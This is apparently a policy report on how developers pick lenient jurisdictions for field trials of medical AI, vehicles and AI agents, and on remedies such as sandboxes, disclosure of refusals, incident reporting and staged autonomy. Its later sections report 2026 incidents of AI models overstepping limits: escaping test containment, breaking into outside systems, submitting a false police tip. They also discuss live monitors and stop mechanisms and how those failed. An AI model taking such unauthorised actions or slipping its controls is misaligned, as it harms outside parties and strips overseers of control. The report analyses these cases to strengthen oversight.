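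Doctronic's choice of Utah looks like jurisdiction shopping. The company has doctors in all 50 states, and it calls the primary care shortage it cites in Utah a nationwide challenge. Oskowitz praised the regulator rather than citing patients' needs when he told Fierce Healthcare that Utah had the "most mature AI sandbox" and commended its interest in data. But the state demanded monthly reports and staged review, so the company was looking more for permission than for weak oversight.

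It is harder to call the pilot ethics dumping. Parts of the definition fit, because most states would have refused the pilot and Utah patients lost the protection of professional discipline. But during the first stage a doctor approved every renewal, and patients kept their right to sue. The charge would be stronger if the state let the system act alone on the evidence available in May. The first term ran until October 2026, and any extension needed a new state decision.

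### What it costs to refuse a trial

Patients are also harmed when a useful tool never reaches them, but incident reports don't record this harm. Korom and colleagues estimated that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda. On that estimate, an extra six months of ethics review would have meant diagnostic errors in about 11,000 visits that the tool could have prevented. Since the study did not show that patients recovered better, the harm to their health could be much smaller, but it would be wrong to assume there was none.

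The strength of this argument depends on what care patients would otherwise have. In Thailand the alternative was a wait of up to ten weeks. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle makes a similar case for Utah. He attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. But Doctronic already offered Utah patients a video visit with a doctor for $39, so the pilot has to be compared with that visit. Removing the doctor mostly saves money and time, which could still matter a good deal to someone without $39 or a free hour.

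There is usually an option between full autonomy and no service. Patients can already use the service at night and in several languages while doctors review each renewal in advance. Extending that review mainly costs the company, which has to pay the doctors.

### Hosts that court trials and hosts that tighten

Other American states are following Utah. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed formal licences for AI medical services, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Utah asked its medical board for help with about 40 new proposals. The office responsible took months to settle the terms of one pilot, so it could easily become the weak point in oversight if it approves even half of them.

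A more ambitious trial began in Saudi Arabia in 2025, when the Shanghai company Synyi AI opened a clinic with a local hospital group in the eastern province. An AI there questions patients, mainly about respiratory complaints, and proposes a treatment for a human doctor to approve. China's 2022 rules on internet medicine bar AI from standing in for a doctor or generating prescriptions automatically. This raises the suspicion of ethics dumping but does not confirm it, because those rules concern online care and the Saudi clinic kept a doctor in charge. The suspicion would be much stronger if the clinic removed the doctor while the Chinese rules were still in force.

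Rwanda is again welcoming foreign developers. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics and their communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. Given its experience with Babylon, the government has good reason to ask who will pay for the models after 2028.

India has moved towards closer control. Its drug regulator published draft guidance on medical device software in October 2025, and its existing device rules require companies to get permission before testing a new device on patients and to compensate those it injures. A developer with a serious product may not mind, since India has far more patients than most host countries and the FDA would ask for much of the same paperwork.

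## Common rules across jurisdictions, and what they cost

A host with less to offer than India may worry that a developer will test in a neighboring jurisdiction instead. Common rules would remove that worry, but they take years to agree on, and any mistake in them would apply in every jurisdiction that shares them. Whether they are worth adopting depends on how much competition between hosts lowers standards.

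### When competition drives standards down

The argument that hosts race to the bottom has four premises: developers can move their trials, the rules decide where they go, hosts gain from the trials, and much of the harm falls on people whose interests the host's officials don't take into account. If all four hold, each host gains by setting slightly weaker rules than its neighbour, and all end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen without competition. The law professor William Cary made a well-known argument of this kind about American company law in 1974. He thought Delaware was earning incorporation fees by favouring managers over shareholders, and that other states were loosening their own laws in response.

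An invented example shows how much depends on the assumptions. Two identical hosts want the same trial, which is worth 10 to whichever gets it. The trial causes the host's residents 2 in harm under strict rules and 5 under lax ones. The developer chooses the host with laxer rules, or chooses at random if the rules are the same. The table gives the average result for one of the hosts.

| | Other host is strict | Other host is lax |
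|---|---|---|
| **This host is strict** | 4 | 0 |
| **This host is lax** | 5 | 2.5 |

Each host does better with lax rules, whatever the other host does. Both therefore relax their rules and get 2.5 each, when they could have had 4 each if both had stayed strict.

The result changes if developers care less about rules. Suppose the rules decide only a share of developers' choices and a coin toss decides the rest. A host then gains from undercutting a strict neighbour only if that share is above 60%, but gains from matching a lax one if it is above 37.5%. A host may therefore have reason to follow a neighbour in loosening its rules, but not to go first. In vehicle testing, the rules seem to matter most when the home state bans a trial or the developer wants to remove the safety driver, so the pressure on hosts is probably greatest for the riskiest tests.

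Moving is also harder than the argument assumes, since few developers can switch states as quickly as Uber did. Uber's safety-driver jobs in Tempe were a real benefit to the city, but the local industry that many hosts hope for is much less certain.

The premise about harm is weakest for cars and drones, because the people they injure or annoy mostly live in the host jurisdiction and can vote there. In the example, a host that counted more than 6 of harm from a lax trial would gain nothing by undercutting a strict neighbour. But officials may overlook harm that falls on visitors or appears after they have left office. If the true harm is 10 and they count only 5, hosts again have reason to undercut each other, even though a lax trial brings the host no net benefit.

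In 1992 Richard Revesz, another law professor, challenged the race-to-the-bottom case for federal pollution standards. He argued that states competing for industry may make sensible trade-offs between jobs and air pollution, and that a federal minimum could shift the competition to taxes or other rules. Likewise, a host that cannot relax its safety conditions might offer developers protection from lawsuits instead.

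### When hosts learn from one another

In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic defence of letting states differ, writing that a single state could try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. Vehicle testing offers some support for this. The Tempe crash influenced Pennsylvania's testing guidance, although Arizona, where it happened, changed little.

Other states can learn from a trial only if someone records the results. If the host state collects no mileage or incident data, its residents are exposed to the trial while its neighbours learn very little. Learning is easier when harm appears quickly and the host can still reverse its decision. Competition between states is more likely to outweigh learning when trials are easy to move, harm appears slowly or falls outside the host state, and hosts keep the results confidential.

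Lancieri and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI regulation* that governments that want to prevent jurisdiction shopping will have to trade the risk of regulatory arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. If a state accepts test results from anywhere, developers can test wherever the rules are lightest. Insisting on local tests prevents this but makes developers repeat work, as PerceptIn found when its Californian data did not count in Indiana.

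Lancieri and colleagues expect countries with similar interests to form clubs with shared rules, and conflicting interests to obstruct wider agreement and push countries towards isolation. Their evidence comes from the history of competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing, so it applies to field trials only by analogy. A club for field trials could be as small as two neighbouring states that accept each other's test records.

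### A national rule in place of local ones

Preemption stops companies from choosing between local rules, as American aviation law already does. Amazon responded to that law by taking its drones to Canada, which suggests that a national rule may only lead companies to choose between countries instead.

Congress has been considering similar rules for the road. On February 10, 2026, a House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to forward the SELF DRIVE Act, which would override state and local bans on driverless passenger cars. The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year highway bill that the National Association of Counties values at $580 billion (NACo, 2026), includes provisions on automated trucks. Because Congress has to renew the highway law in some form, those provisions have a better chance of passing than they would alone. Including them in the highway bill also means that states could lose powers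 as a minor part of a deal over road funding.

The highway bill has moved slowly. In July, *Graves* (Ogozalek, 2026) reported that it would not reach the House floor until after the August recess. The current law was due to expire on September 30, and a Senate committee chair was considering an extension to December 11 (Ogozalek, *Capito eyes highway extension through Dec. 11 in spending stopgap*, 2026). Negotiators still had work to do in mid-September, according to *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* (Wilson, 2026). Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

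Federal safety requirements for driving behaviour could also displace some state rules without a vote in Congress. The administration is still developing these requirements in response to road mishaps, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Meanwhile, Chenoweth (2026) describes in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* how states are writing their own truck rules amid public wariness and lawsuits.

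Some local officials, as well as companies that want fewer rules, support national standards. San Francisco's leaders back a bill from Representative Kevin Mullin that would stop self-driving cars from impeding emergency crews anywhere in the country, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). A federal standard could give the city protection that it cannot enact itself.

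The effect of a national rule depends on whether it is a minimum or a ceiling. Under a minimum, states can still require more. The NTSB's call for federal review before testing, alongside state permits, fits that model. A minimum stops states from attracting developers with weaker rules, but developers can still compare states whose rules go beyond it. A ceiling ends that comparison, which is what a company wants if it objects to satisfying fifty sets of rules.

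A ceiling can also raise the total risk. In the earlier cost model, a trial had a 2% chance of a serious incident in the strict jurisdiction and a 5% chance in the lax one. If half of all trials take place under lax rules, the average risk is 3.5%, and a national rule that allowed 4% would raise it. If nine in ten trials take place under lax rules, the average is 4.7%, and the same rule would lower it. As more developers choose lax jurisdictions, a weaker national standard can still reduce harm.

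Much American car testing has stayed in California, so a ceiling for cars would have to be nearly as strict as California's rules to be an improvement. For heavy trucks, a fairly modest national standard might have been enough while California's ban kept their testing in other states. These comparisons assume that the number of trials stays the same, but a single set of rules would make testing cheaper, and developers might do more of it.

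The federal driving standards are unfinished, so a law that removed state permits now could leave nothing in their place. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the standards are ready.

Congress could also set an end date for preemption. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. An end date would limit the damage from a poor national standard, but three years is long enough for a developer to start and finish a trial under it.

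### Europe's supervised sandboxes

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a single law that national authorities apply. Each member country must set up or join at least one AI regulatory sandbox, where a company tests its system under a plan agreed with the regulator. The original deadline was August 2, 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved it to August 2, 2027.

Shared law does not guarantee equal supervision. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, expects companies to practise "sandbox arbitrage" by applying wherever they think approval and supervision will be easiest. Countries have wide discretion over how they run their sandboxes, and opening one early can help a country present itself as a launchpad for AI businesses. A regulator known as friendly to technology may therefore attract more applicants than its neighbours. Marcelin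 (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, also warns that some authorities will have fewer resources and that companies may choose the less stringent sandboxes.

Ahern also worries that few companies will want to take part. Most cannot get any law relaxed in an EU sandbox. A company that follows its plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the AI Act, but it leaves without any presumption that its system complies. Larger firms may prefer to pay for legal advice and follow technical standards. If sandboxes offer so little, companies have little reason to look for the easiest one, so Ahern's two worries partly offset each other.

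A lenient sandbox would become more valuable if other countries had to accept its results. Under the AI Act, participation in a sandbox is meant to be "mutually and uniformly recognised" across the Union. Recognition saves an honest company from repeating its tests, but it also gives a report from the most lenient sandbox the same standing as one from the strictest.

To keep the sandboxes alike, the Commission adopted common rules on November 10, 2026, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law. The rules call for transparent admission criteria, a fair process and time-limited participation. An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), gave authorities three months to decide on an application. Its selection criteria included the company's need for a sandbox, the public benefit and the novelty of the system. Risk controls would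 be set later, in the sandbox plan. The draft's application rules did not require applicants to say whether another country had already turned the project down.

So far, companies have had few sandboxes to choose from. Ahern found that only Spain's was operating in mid-2025. Spain's sandbox received 44 applications in its first round and accepted 12.

### European tests outside a sandbox

A developer can also test in public without entering a sandbox. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. This is roughly the distinction between laboratory tests and field trials.

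The conditions appear in *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article from before the 2026 amendment. They apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The developer must submit a testing plan to the authority in the country where it will run the test, and in most cases register the test in an EU database. A developer based outside the EU also needs a legal representative there. A test can last six months, and the developer can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.

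Participants must give informed consent, except in some law enforcement tests. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their data. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, the developer must also tell them how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded. Inspectors can arrive unannounced. The developer must report any serious incident, and must either fix the problem at once or suspend the test until it does.

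On paper, this is stricter than anything American states require for a road test with a safety driver. Its weak point is that a plan counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days, unless national law rules out approval by silence. An authority that receives ten plans a month and can review only four would let six through unread. A developer looking for light supervision could then choose the country with the busiest authority, even if that country's government wanted strict supervision.

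The July 2026 amendment extended these tests to AI in products such as medical devices. For another group of products, which includes cars and aircraft, it lets each country decide whether to allow real-world tests under the Act. A country that allows them must write a framework for them, alone or with other countries, and must notify the Commission first.

Every framework must include consent, the time limits, incident reports and liability for damage. It does not have to include registration in the EU database, which would have let other hosts look up a developer's earlier tests in one place. It also does not have to require that the system's decisions be reversible, which would make little sense for cars because braking cannot be undone. Car developers will therefore still have national differences to compare. Consent also remains a problem on the road, because the rules require it from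 test participants, who presumably include a passenger but not a cyclist beside the car.

Companies currently face little pressure to enter either kind of supervised test. The main duties on high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until then, a company can put many of these systems into ordinary service without meeting those duties.

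### State sandboxes that waive the rules

Utah and Texas use sandboxes to relax the law. Utah's 2024 AI law created the office behind the prescription pilot. The office negotiates with each company over which state rules to set aside, for an initial period of up to a year. Texas has run a programme under its AI law since January 2026. Approved companies can test for up to 36 months without certain state licences, but must report to the state every quarter.

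Competition is more direct here than in Europe because companies come for the waiver itself. A company that dislikes Utah's terms can ask Texas for better ones, and either state can match the other's offer, though federal law still limits what either state can offer. The office that recruits companies may also supervise them, which would make it awkward for that office to stop a trial it has promoted.

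Utah publishes its agreement with Doctronic, so other states can copy the staged reviews as well as the waivers. A state that joins the competition could make publishing the agreement and the results a condition of every waiver. This would put little burden on the state and would let its neighbours learn from its tests.

### Rules that follow the developer

A jurisdiction with a large market can attach conditions to a trial wherever it takes place. For example, the FDA asks how a foreign study obtained consent, and California requires failure reports on truck miles driven in Texas. Neither needs the host jurisdiction's agreement. But the conditions don't affect a developer that never wants to sell in that market.

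The AI Act also applies to foreign companies that put a system on the EU market or whose system's output is used there, as Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) explain in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. But its purpose is to protect people in the Union. A European company that tests a system on patients in Kenya, and uses the output only there, may owe those patients nothing under the Act. The FDA's rule protects people in the host country better.

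Companies can also reduce their duties without moving. Yew and colleagues sort the ways to do this under the AI Act into three groups: staying outside its scope, fitting into an exemption, and getting into a category with lighter duties. All of them follow the Act's wording but defeat its purpose. The Act is so new that most of their examples are predictions or come from other fields. Still, the examples give regulators good reason to look more at what a system does to people and less at how the company labels it.

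Liability can follow the developer as well. Under the AI Act, a company remains liable for damage it causes during a test, whether or not the test is in a sandbox. The details depend partly on national law, and the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. Ahern suggests compulsory insurance for companies in sandboxes, which would also cover damages that start-ups are too poor to pay. A developer's home jurisdiction could let people injured in trials abroad sue in its courts, since the developer probably keeps most of its assets in that jurisdiction.

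### Telling the next host about a refusal

Persistent applicants can get past careful regulators even if no host lowers its standards. Suppose each host refuses 80% of unsafe trials, and the hosts make their mistakes independently. A developer with an unsafe trial then has a 20% chance of approval from any one host. If it applies to five, the chance that at least one approves is 67%. That host may never learn about the other applications.

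Requiring applicants to disclose refusals would make it harder for them to get approval from another host. Suppose one applicant in ten is unsafe, and each host refuses 80% of unsafe applicants and 10% of safe ones. An applicant with one refusal then has a 47% chance of being unsafe, so the next host should look much more closely. It should still make its own decision, because more than half of the refused applicants are safe, and they could not test anywhere if every host copied the first refusal.

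The next host also needs to know why an application was refused. Spain turned down 32 of its first 44 sandbox applicants, and some may have been safe projects for which the regulator had no room. The duty to disclose refusals should also cover applications withdrawn before a decision, since a developer could otherwise avoid disclosure by withdrawing when a refusal looked likely. Refusals should be disclosed along with suspensions and serious incidents.

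Parts of such a system already exist. American companies report crashes to NHTSA regardless of the state where they happen. A European authority that suspends a sandbox test over a serious risk must tell the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Neither arrangement covers ordinary refusals. Confidentiality is another obstacle, because business plans, trade secrets and other information that companies supply to Spain's sandbox must stay confidential permanently. Regulators would need an exception that let them share refusals and incidents without the technical details.

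Disclosure could also give developers a reason to apply first to the most lenient host and avoid strict ones altogether, because they would have to report any refusal to every later host. A host can reduce this problem by also asking where else the developer considered testing and why it did not apply there, though the answers will be hard to check.

A host can start without a treaty by adding these questions to its application form and withdrawing the permit if an answer proves false. Most of the other remedies need more people to agree.

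| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| National ceiling | Shopping between states | Shopping abroad, and a low standard may apply everywhere | Congress, or a federal regulator within its powers |
| National minimum | Competition below the minimum | Shopping among states above it | Congress, or a federal regulator within its powers |
| EU sandboxes | Tests that no regulator sees, and doubt about what the law requires | Companies can stay out or pick the easiest | EU lawmakers for the common rules, each country for its own sandbox |
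| State sandboxes | Old rules that block a useful trial | States can outbid each other with waivers | The host state and the company |
| Conditions on market entry | Use of evidence from badly run trials | Developers that never enter that market | The market jurisdiction alone |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Developers that leave others to bear the cost of harm | Harm that victims cannot trace or prove | The legislature of the host or home jurisdiction |
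| Disclosure of refusals and incidents | Repeated applications to hosts that know nothing of earlier ones | False answers, and developers that avoid strict hosts | The host alone, with other authorities needed to check the answers |

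## How to oversee field trials of AI agents

Most of these remedies assume that a trial has a single host jurisdiction. A car test does, because some authority governs the road. But a test of an AI agent can involve several countries at once, including those where the developer is based, where its servers run, where the user lives, and where anyone owns a website or database that the agent uses.

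### Where an agent's trial takes place

Suppose a Californian developer runs an agent on servers in Norway, and a test user in Germany asks it to book a holiday in Kenya. The agent enters the wrong dates on a lodge's website, and the lodge turns other guests away. The lodge bears the loss, and the Kenyan authorities have never heard of the developer.

A developer can choose where it is based, though moving is slow. It can also rent servers wherever there is capacity and open accounts to users one country at a time. If it lets the agent browse freely, however, it gives up control over where the websites the agent uses are located, because the agent picks them as it works. The developer could keep that control by confining the agent to a list of permitted sites, but this would limit what the agent can do.

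With self-driving vehicles, the authority where people get hurt can usually stop a road test. Kenya could perhaps block the AI agent's traffic, if it could recognise that traffic, but only California, Norway and the developer can easily switch the agent off. Residents of California and Norway may be among the people least affected by the agent.

### What happened in 2026

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described several kinds of unintended action that Claude had taken on real websites and servers. These included submitting sensitive forms and reaching data that a site had restricted. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but outsiders cannot easily check that judgment because the company did not name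 the organisations, partly at their request.

In the best-documented case, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip on July 18 to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected webpages. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), the police first heard of the tip 81 days later, on October 7, when Anthropic told them.

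More serious incidents had come to light in July. During an internal security test, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems, Android Authority reports. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a contractor's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. None of the affected organisations had noticed, according to Fortune (2026).

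A government can make similar mistakes. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude had taken unauthorised actions during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately switched on internet access for that test.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the safeguards the company now uses during research, internal use and release. Training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

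Nobody had asked a host to admit any of these tests. Some were field trials by design, because the developer or tester sent an agent onto live websites to see how it performed. The others became field trials by accident, when a test that was meant to be sealed turned out to be open.

### An invented trial

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests 10,000 agents for 90 days, and each takes 20 actions a day on other people's websites. That makes 18 million actions. If one action in a million harms an outsider, the trial causes 18 incidents.

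Suppose the developer asks one country for permission, and a tenth of the websites the agents use are in that country. The host should expect about two incidents, and the other 16 will happen in places that hadn't agreed to the trial. Even the host has a 17% chance of seeing none. A country with 1% of the websites has an 84% chance of seeing none, so its regulator could conclude from accurate local records that the trial was harmless. Somebody has to add up the incidents across countries, and only the developer has the records to do it.

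The real rate could be far from one in a million. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that a later, wider search found four cases in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. Most of those transcripts presumably recorded work that had little chance of reaching an outsider. Neither figure is a rate per action, and a developer could make its trial look thousands of times safer by including harmless work in the total. A host should ask for the number of incidents per action taken on services the developer doesn't control.

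The speed of the response also matters a great deal. The agents in the invented trial take 200,000 actions a day, so if the developer took 81 days to tell the first victim, the agents would have taken about 16 million of their 18 million actions by then. Fortune (2026) reported that, under procedures OpenAI announced in August, its monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff must pause the run if they cannot rule out the concern within another 30. The agents would take about 8,300 actions in that hour, and about 80 in the 35 seconds that OpenAI now allows for a stop.

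These averages may understate the danger because all 10,000 agents run the same model. If a popular website changes its booking form, thousands of them could make the same mistake within minutes.

### Which tools carry over

The tools that hosts use for vehicles, drones and medicine mostly work for agents, but often a different party has to apply them.

| Tool | Does it carry over? | What must change | Who could apply it |
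|---|---|---|---|
| Entry permit | Partly | It lists services and permitted actions instead of roads | The country of the developer's base or servers |
| Staged autonomy | Yes | Stages depend on how easily someone can undo an action | The developer, with a regulator checking |
| Incident reports | Yes | The affected party gets one too, wherever it is | The developer's home jurisdiction |
| Graduated restriction | Yes | It removes particular tools, sites or permissions | The developer, the company running the servers, website owners and regulators |
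| Conditions on imported evidence | Yes | Records show the model version and what it was allowed to do | Any large market |
| Consent | Partly | Website owners agree before the test | The developer, under rules set by its home or host |

**Entry permits.** OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes something close to a permit for training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain advanced training runs. It treats a full safety case as a goal to work towards, because new abilities are hard to predict. Without an official to read the documentation, though, developers would be certifying themselves.

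A regulator writing permit conditions could start from the conditions Anthropic set in August for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with weakened security safeguards. The tester normally keeps the agent off the internet and verifies this before every evaluation. The tester must tell the agent which targets and actions are allowed, and run a live monitor that ends the exercise if the agent goes beyond them. It should also check that the task is possible, since an agent given an impossible task often looks for another way to finish it.

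These conditions apply to security tests, not to customers who use models with ordinary safeguards. But an agent can send a false tip to the police without any hacking skill. A permit should therefore depend on whether the agent can submit, buy, delete or publish something outside the developer's control.

**Staged autonomy.** A developer could start with 100 agents instead of 10,000. In 30 days they would take 60,000 actions and, at the invented rate, cause 0.06 incidents. The smaller trial limits the harm but reveals almost nothing about rare failures. By the same arithmetic as for truck miles, the agents would have to take three million actions without an incident to give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, which would take 100 agents about four years.

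It makes sense to expand what an agent is allowed to do in stages. It might at first only read pages, then draft forms for a person to send, then send forms itself where a mistake is easy to reverse. Payments, deletions and reports to the police would come last, if at all. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes a similar scheme that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published in February 2026. It has four levels, and an agent gains autonomy by showing that it can be trusted.

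Human approval is practical only for some actions. If a reviewer needs ten seconds for each, approving all 200,000 actions a day would take about 70 full-time staff. If only one action in a hundred changes anything, one person could review those in under six hours. But that person would approve 2,000 mostly harmless requests a day and could easily stop paying attention, as Uber's safety driver did. A regulator could have the developer include some requests that should be refused and report how many the reviewers catch.

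A new model version should go back a stage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a useful check. After an agent misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI replayed a small set of the same situations with new monitoring, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor. A regulator could keep a similar set of situations, add cases the developer hasn't seen, and test each new version on them.

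**Incident reports.** A trial host should require reports of any unauthorised action that changes something on an outsider's system, because small incidents reveal a fault before it does serious damage. Existing laws on advanced AI are aimed at much larger harms than a false tip in a spam folder. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, deals with catastrophic and systemic risks from released models and, in some cases, from internal use.

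LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers voluntary reports insufficient. It wants mandatory reporting, the power to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into how companies use models internally. The power to investigate matters because the developer holds nearly all the evidence, as Cruise did with its video. After its July incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic says METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period and interview staff, who may share confidential information. That is probably better access than most regulators have, but the agreement's initial term was eight weeks, and it can't be extended without Anthropic's consent.

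A regulator can restrict software in finer steps than it can restrict a car. It can require the developer to block one website, remove the agents' ability to submit forms, or run fewer agents. Anthropic has a monitor that blocks a single suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October disclosures, it went further and cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could guarantee control, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

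False alarms limit how well live monitoring works. If a monitor wrongly flags one action in a thousand, the hypothetical trial would produce 200 false alarms a day. Two or three people could check these at five minutes each. If the monitor wrongly flags one in a hundred, the trial would need about 20 people, who would be tempted to dismiss alarms without checking them properly. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives.

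The host should also see the stop mechanism work, in a drill before the trial and in unannounced drills during it. OpenAI announced its alert procedure in August, but its means of stopping the model failed in the September incident, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A host would have learned very little about that weakness from a written procedure.

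The same agent can run in every country, so its test results should apply abroad more readily than test miles driven by self-driving trucks. The results still depend on the language, the websites and above all the agent's permissions. An agent that behaved well when it could only read email may not behave well when it can send it. Regulators in a large market could accept foreign results if the developer supplies complete incident records and shows that the website owners had agreed to the test, much as the FDA asks how a foreign study obtained consent.

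Consent is easier to get for tests of AI agents than for tests of autonomous cars. Nobody can ask every pedestrian on a route, but a developer that keeps a list of permitted sites can ask each owner. The owner can then set limits or provide a copy of the site for testing. It is harder to protect the people a site's content concerns. If the Philadelphia police had agreed to a test on their live page, the families of murder victims would still have had no say. Owners of sites that deal with crime, health or emergencies should offer only a copy.

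### Identifying and registering agents

Website owners can't refuse or report an agent they mistake for a person. Proposals to fix this fall into two groups. Identification, like a car's number plate, would let website owners recognise an agent and find out who runs it. Registration would give an authority a list of agents and the people responsible for them.

Kurtz and Krawiecka write mainly for companies that run agents. They report that in large organisations, software accounts and credentials outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1, and that most organisations cannot say what their AI systems can access or who is responsible when those systems cause harm. One model they describe records each time one agent passes work to another, so that an investigator can trace a harmful action back to whoever started it.

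Some of the technology for identifying agents already exists. In April 2025 Google published a protocol in which each agent has a card that lists its abilities and how other systems should verify it. A US federal cybersecurity centre began a project on agent identity and authorisation in 2026. Both should help cooperative businesses first. A small website with no special software would need something simpler, such as a line in each request with the developer's name, a trial number and a contact address.

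With such a label, the Philadelphia police could have complained to Anthropic in July if they had seen the tip. The developer's network should attach the label, because an agent that works around obstacles might drop a label it controlled. But if websites block every labelled agent, developers will have a reason to leave the labels off, so the duty to label would need a penalty for breaking it.

A register would be harder to run across borders. Kurtz and Krawiecka think the European, American and Chinese frameworks for AI conflict in ways a company cannot fully reconcile. Registering each agent would also be impractical if a developer can start 10,000 in a minute. It would be enough to register each field trial once, listing the developer, model, permissions and dates, and let other countries search the entry.

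### American control over advanced models

A developer's home government can decide where a trial may take place, even when the host jurisdiction is willing. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to Al Habtoor Research Centre. By its own terms, the order created no licence requirement. Just Security pointed out that the order relied on no law that would allow such a requirement, and expected the courts to block any attempt to impose one without that legal basis.

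On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls instead. The Brennan Center (2026) called the result a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the administration revoked public access over security fears. By the end of August Anthropic was again referring to customers who used the model, so at least some access had returned. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. It objected to making this the long-term default, according to RANE (2026).

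The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, a group with different politics, took much the same view of the order in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects to arbitrary action after the fact.

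The June ban means that a foreign host's trial can end overnight for reasons unrelated to its conduct. A clinic or ministry that depends on the agent needs another way to do the work, as Rwanda did when Babylon collapsed. The host also can't rely on American approval, because it doesn't know what the US government checked.

A review shortly before release also comes too late for many field trials. The July break-ins happened during evaluations, and OpenAI's September incident in a restricted training environment. The Philadelphia tip came from a model already on sale. A government that wants to prevent such incidents has to set conditions on testing and internal use, whether or not a release is near.

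### Whether developers would shop for a host

A developer has a reason to shop for a jurisdiction only if some authority might refuse to allow a test. Few agent tests currently need permission, so moving one would bring little benefit, and there is no sign that a developer moved any of the 2026 tests to escape a rule. That could change if some countries start to require permits.

The easiest response would be to release a product country by country. At AEI, an American think tank, a critic of pre-release vetting says European regulation has already delayed product launches. If so, users elsewhere get unfinished versions first. But an agent available only in Texas can still fill in a form on a French website, so this kind of jurisdiction shopping would protect European users, but not other Europeans, from unfinished agents.

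Waivers for particular sectors are more likely to attract developers. Medicine, law and finance already require licences, so an agent that works in them may need a regulator to relax a rule, as Utah did for prescription renewals. The state that grants the waiver can at least observe the trial. It should limit the waiver to services and customers within its borders, because it cannot consent on behalf of people elsewhere.

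A developer could also run a test through a subsidiary in a country with no rules. If the same engineers still controlled the same model from California, perhaps little would change except the name on the contract. Regulators can deal with this by placing the duty on whoever can stop the agents. Export controls would be another obstacle, since a ban on foreign use could cut off the subsidiary too.

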